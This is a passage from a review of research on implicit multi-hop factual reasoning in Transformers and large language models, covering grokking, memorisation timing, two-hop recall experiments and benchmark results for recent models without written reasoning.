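The study varied the training data but kept every pretraining run at 800,000 steps and 39.3 billion tokens. This amounted to between about 100 and 650 passes through the text, depending on how much the researchers had added. They report only final scores from a single run of each condition, so readers can't tell whether accuracy on the exposed group rose suddenly, gradually or only after the network had memorised its data.

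Longer training probably wouldn't have helped with the held-out group. Ordinary networks stayed at zero on Test-OO for millions of steps, even at much higher ratios, and the held-out group is harder because no one in it ever appears in a chain. In the symbolic experiments, hidden states from first hops aligned with familiar ones, but here no ID facts lead to the held-out group's members, so their hidden states have no familiar ones to align with. The study has no questions that cross between the groups, so it is unclear whether the first hop, the second or both would fail.

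Its conclusion that implicit reasoning requires exposure to two-hop text is too broad. The experiments support it for ordinary Transformers trained on these formats, but the looped networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on Wikidata could often chain two facts that had never appeared in a chain.

A looped network can still succeed when the groups are completely separate. The one in *DiscoLoop* that scored 8.3 per cent on a separate graph could already identify the bridge entity there. When the researchers mixed that entity's input vector into the hidden state between the two loops, accuracy on both graphs rose to nearly 100 per cent with no further training. The network had failed because of the form in which the bridge entity reached the second hop, as in Zhang and Chen's looped networks.

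## Evidence from large language models

The networks described so far trained on the same facts hundreds or thousands of times. A large language model usually goes through its pretraining text about once, and the text mixes easy and hard material, so there is no single point at which the model has fitted its training data. But a common fact, such as who Barack Obama married, appears on a great many web pages, so the model can train on it many times in a single pass. Something like grokking could therefore happen at a different time for each fact without being visible in the overall training loss.

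### Dating memorisation in a single pass

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for such delays in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It compared ten checkpoints (saved copies of the model) spaced evenly through pretraining, using 10,000 training texts each from mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry.

For each text they tracked the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Let ℓ(t) be the loss on a text at checkpoint t, and T the final checkpoint. The text counts as memorised from checkpoint t* if, at every checkpoint from t* onwards,

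ℓ(t) ≤ ε and |ℓ(t) − ℓ(T)| ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small thresholds. The loss has to be low and stay close to its final value.

Li and colleagues grouped the texts by this date and grouped benchmark questions by the point from which the model always answered them correctly. They then matched text groups to question groups by similarity of meaning. In the matched groups they show, accuracy jumped well after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for groups that the model memorised later. Accuracy in mathematics and code rose only after the model had memorised many more texts than it needed for commonsense and chemistry. They call this "local grokking" because different parts of the data shift at different times.

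"Memorised" is used loosely here, because in a nearly single pass the loss on a text can fall before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and in such cases the model is already generalising from other texts. Their grouping also guarantees a jump in accuracy. If a group contains only questions that the model answers reliably from step 245,000, its accuracy has to rise by then. The evidence is therefore the gap between that step and the step at which the matching texts count as memorised, and it depends on how good the match is. The gap is also measured coarsely, since the checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart.

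### Routes through the model

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Li and colleagues used these choices to look for changes that continue after the loss has levelled off:

- **Pathway distance** compares two texts. They listed the experts that did most of the work in each layer for each text, then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other.
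- **Pathway consistency** follows one text upwards and measures how similar the chosen experts are in neighbouring layers, using cosine similarity between the router's vectors for them.

The texts' routes through the model diverged while it memorised them and converged afterwards. Routes changed most in the lowest layers, but kept diverging in the last layer. Benchmark accuracy correlated strongly with both route distance (−0.93 to −0.98) and route consistency (0.92 to 0.99). Its correlation with training loss, which should be negative, ranged from −0.07 to 0.79.

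These high correlations are less impressive than they look, because Li and colleagues left out every checkpoint before accuracy began its steady rise. Each of their rank correlations for mathematics is a value that four checkpoints would produce if two had equal scores. Any two quantities that move steadily in one direction over four checkpoints will correlate strongly. Li and colleagues recommend the measures for monitoring a model during training, but their rule for choosing memorised texts uses the final checkpoint, which isn't available until the run ends.

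Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise another objection. The raw checkpoints can't follow instructions well enough for the benchmarks, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned each one with LoRA before testing it. A late rise in accuracy might come partly from this fine-tuning, for example if later checkpoints respond to it better. Li and colleagues kept the fine-tuning light and report that changing its size made little difference, which weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. A more basic limitation for factual inference is that none of Li and colleagues' benchmarks isolates questions that combine two facts the model already knows.

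### Delayed generalisation in grammar

Muckatira and colleagues avoided fine-tuning by testing grammar, which only requires checking which of two sentences a model gives a higher probability. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on ordinary web text for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The test items came from BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs like "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", in which only one sentence is grammatical.

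For each pair, they picked out the short phrase that contains the grammatical contrast. A pair counted as exposed if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. This division stood in for the usual split between training and test data. In five areas of grammar, accuracy passed 80 per cent on exposed pairs before it did on unexposed pairs. The lag was short for regular subject–verb agreement and longer for irregular past participles.

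To check that the lag wasn't due to chance, they compared it with the lags from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. Five of the six areas that met their other criteria passed this test in at least two of three runs, and they dropped the sixth, which had no lag. But random splits don't control for word frequency. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model handles better early in training anyway. The split also counts a phrase as "exposed" if it occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have passed 80 per cent on some of these phrases before it encountered them.

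The delay also differs from classic grokking because 80 per cent is well short of saturation and the whole run is a very early stage of pretraining. But the internal changes are similar to those seen in grokking. During the lag, the model's representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences became easier to separate, and a few attention heads came to focus on the word that determines the correct form.

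Even a clear case of grokking in grammar would be weak evidence about two-hop factual inference. A model that has learnt subject–verb agreement can apply it to a new noun without any stored information about the phrase. To name Barack's wife's brother, a model needs a general way of chaining facts and two arbitrary facts, and it must be able to retrieve the second after identifying Michelle. In the synthetic experiments, ordinary Transformers learnt to chain many facts but failed to chain those they had seen only in isolation, a failure that has no counterpart in grammar.

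### Two-hop recall in earlier models

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested for each step separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 two-hop prompts based on Wikidata. To test the first step, they changed a prompt about the singer of "Thriller" into one about the singer of "Superstition" and checked whether the hidden state moved towards "Stevie Wonder". To test the second, they strengthened the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether its answer moved towards the one it gave when the prompt named him.

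The first step worked as expected in about 70 per cent of cases and the second in about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Both worked in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent by chance. If the two steps were independent, both would work in about 42 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.6), so the averages give no sign that success at one step was correlated with success at the other. The evidence was much stronger for some types of question, and for up to 23 per cent of the 52 types, both steps worked more than 80 per cent of the time. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

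A later test by Yang and colleagues removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models combined the facts 80 per cent of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5 per cent when it was a year. An average over all questions can therefore hide near-total failure on some types.

### Facts learnt in separate documents

With natural facts, it is hard to rule out that a model has already seen the conclusion. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore taught pretrained models invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. For example, one pair of facts was that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They made 693 pairs. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question, with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, the models trained only on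 the single facts, each in 30 wordings.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learnt the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four were at chance on the 243 held-out pairs. The two models whose probabilities could be measured did not even give the right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen one.

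Balesni and colleagues then tried to make the model perform the two lookups in order. In Llama 3, they trained layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, so that the second lookup could follow the first. In another experiment, they trained a middle-layer state to resemble the bridge entity. Neither method helped, so storing the second fact in higher layers is evidently not enough. They suspect that a representation suited to outputting "Hay" is unsuited to looking up facts about Hay. Zhang and Chen's looped networks failed at low ratios for a similar reason.

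The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also sometimes combine a new fact with one from pretraining. Llama 3 learnt, for example, that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. It could recall only about 65 per cent of the second facts, so it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it could recall. Since the invented person never appeared in pretraining, the model can't have stored the conclusions then.

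Balesni and colleagues found this success surprising and did not explain it, but the synthetic experiments suggest a possible explanation. Ordinary Transformers fail on Test-OO questions, which combine two isolated facts, but can succeed on Test-OI questions. A question that combines a new fact with a following fact the model has already used as a second hop is closer to Test-OI. Pretraining text may often refer to Scala indirectly, which would train the model to use facts about Scala as second hops. The experiment always put the new fact first. A test of the explanation would be to teach the model a new fact about Scala and then ask for it through a description of Scala that the model already knew.

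The failure with two new facts is limited evidence about large models. Each trained chain had two facts and one conclusion, so φ, the ratio of conclusions to facts, was 0.5, and no fact appeared in more than one chain. Even a network trained from scratch would probably keep memorising at that ratio. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining text has a high enough ratio.

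### Current models without written reasoning

Newer models are much better at immediate answers. The questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* combine facts that are unlikely to have appeared together, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always giving the commonest answer would score below 5 per cent. Greenblatt also tried adding filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

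| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

Filler contains no reasoning and adds no layers, so the gain must come from computation the model does at the extra positions. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so the ability doesn't always grow with each release. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning. He supplied the start of each response to prevent it, and marked a response wrong if it still returned reasoning.

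In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models in October 2026 with reasoning switched off. They built chains of facts from Wikidata and used only those for which a model correctly answered a separate question about each fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models got 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions right from memory, and at most 12 per cent once chains reached four hops.

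The same models did far better when the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains. They answered every two-hop question and at least 94 per cent of three-hop questions correctly. An inability to chain facts therefore does not explain why they stop at two hops from memory. When the facts are in the prompt, attention can retrieve the second one at whatever layer the model needs it, but a fact in the weights has to be stored where the second lookup takes place. The scores from memory may also overstate the models' ability, because entities that are not neighbours in a chain could still occur together in ordinary text, even though Detkov and colleagues excluded chains where Wikidata links such entities directly.

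OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to go further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times, with no reasoning tokens. One family of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor gave his name to the airport of a certain capital. Describing the capital less directly adds steps, and accuracy (in per cent) falls:

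| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rary, and Sol's at two or three. The test is informal. Repeating a question 20 times shows how reliably a model answers it, but 24 questions are too few to estimate general accuracy. However, he wrote many of the questions himself, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

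He suspects that looping is responsible, because a looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. That would fit the synthetic experiments, where running the same layers again let networks chain facts they had seen only in isolation. He reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater intelligence rather than to recurrence. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, extra depth alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, but depth doesn't show whether early and late steps share weights. Nobody has published a comparison of Astra with an otherwise identical model that doesn't loop.

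### Whether large models use the same circuit

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model identified the bridge entity and then used it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions that two older models, GPT-J and Llama 3, answered correctly. It used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe its content. In GPT-J's last-token states for two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable at layer 7.8 on average and the answer at 8.4, the order a two-step circuit would produce. For three-hop questions, the answer became readable at about layer 5, before the two bridge entities, which became readable at about layers 10 and 11.

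That order would make sense if the model directly associated the first entity with the answer, but it is hard to reconcile with looking up one entity after another. Lin and colleagues also found that correct two-hop answers in fine-tuned language models consistently coincided with such direct associations. They suggest that pretraining supplies something like their identity examples, because ordinary text gives models many examples of copying and restating names. Neither result excludes a two-step pathway running alongside the direct association, and a model doesn't necessarily use an entity just because it is readable. But we can't assume that the eight-layer circuit from the synthetic experiments carries over to large language models.

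### Did the ability emerge through grokking?

In their January 2026 survey, Pan and colleagues state that implicit multi-hop ability "emerges via *grokking*", and that it often appears suddenly. Language models must acquire the ability during training, since a network with random weights can't answer questions, but the evidence that it emerges through grokking, and often suddenly, comes mainly from small networks. The survey cites Boshi Wang's and Ye's experiments on symbolic graphs, Abramov's on a small, mostly generated dataset, and a study of how starting weights and weight decay affect learning. Abramov's network never learnt to chain isolated facts, and in the symbolic experiments the network changed gradually inside and its accuracy rose fairly gradually. The survey also cites Li and colleagues, who followed a large model through pretraining but did not test two-hop facts.

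The closest evidence on when ordinary pretraining produces two-hop ability comes from *Physics of Language Models*, for which Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, linked three new people to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and then asked for Bob's birth year. All the models could retrieve a stated year almost perfectly from a short prompt. On the two-hop question, nearly all scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50 per cent, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

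Only the largest of these models could do two-hop reasoning, though much smaller ones could easily do simple retrieval. But the facts were in the prompt, not in the weights, and Allen-Zhu reports these scores only for finished models, so we can't tell from them whether the ability arrived late in training or whether the smaller models would ever have acquired it. He recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining, which would be a different way to develop the ability than simply training for longer.

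Large models could also have learned to combine facts in other ways. Balesni's same-document experiment shows that models can connect facts that appear side by side, and in the biography experiment of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, two-hop answers depended on which people had appeared in two-hop text. Commercial models also go through extensive training after pretraining. The scores of Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra are good evidence that large models can combine facts in one pass, but they cannot be used to determine when in training the ability appeared or whether a delay preceded it.

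Testing this would require an open model with saved checkpoints and a searchable training corpus. Researchers could then determine when the model first knows both facts, when it first combines them, and how often each fact had appeared in chains by then. They would also have to keep testing the model afterwards, because the ability can fade, as it did in the small networks that Zhang and Chen trained on every token. Removing the parts of the training signal that depended on the particular training set raised those networks' peak accuracy but did not stop the decline.
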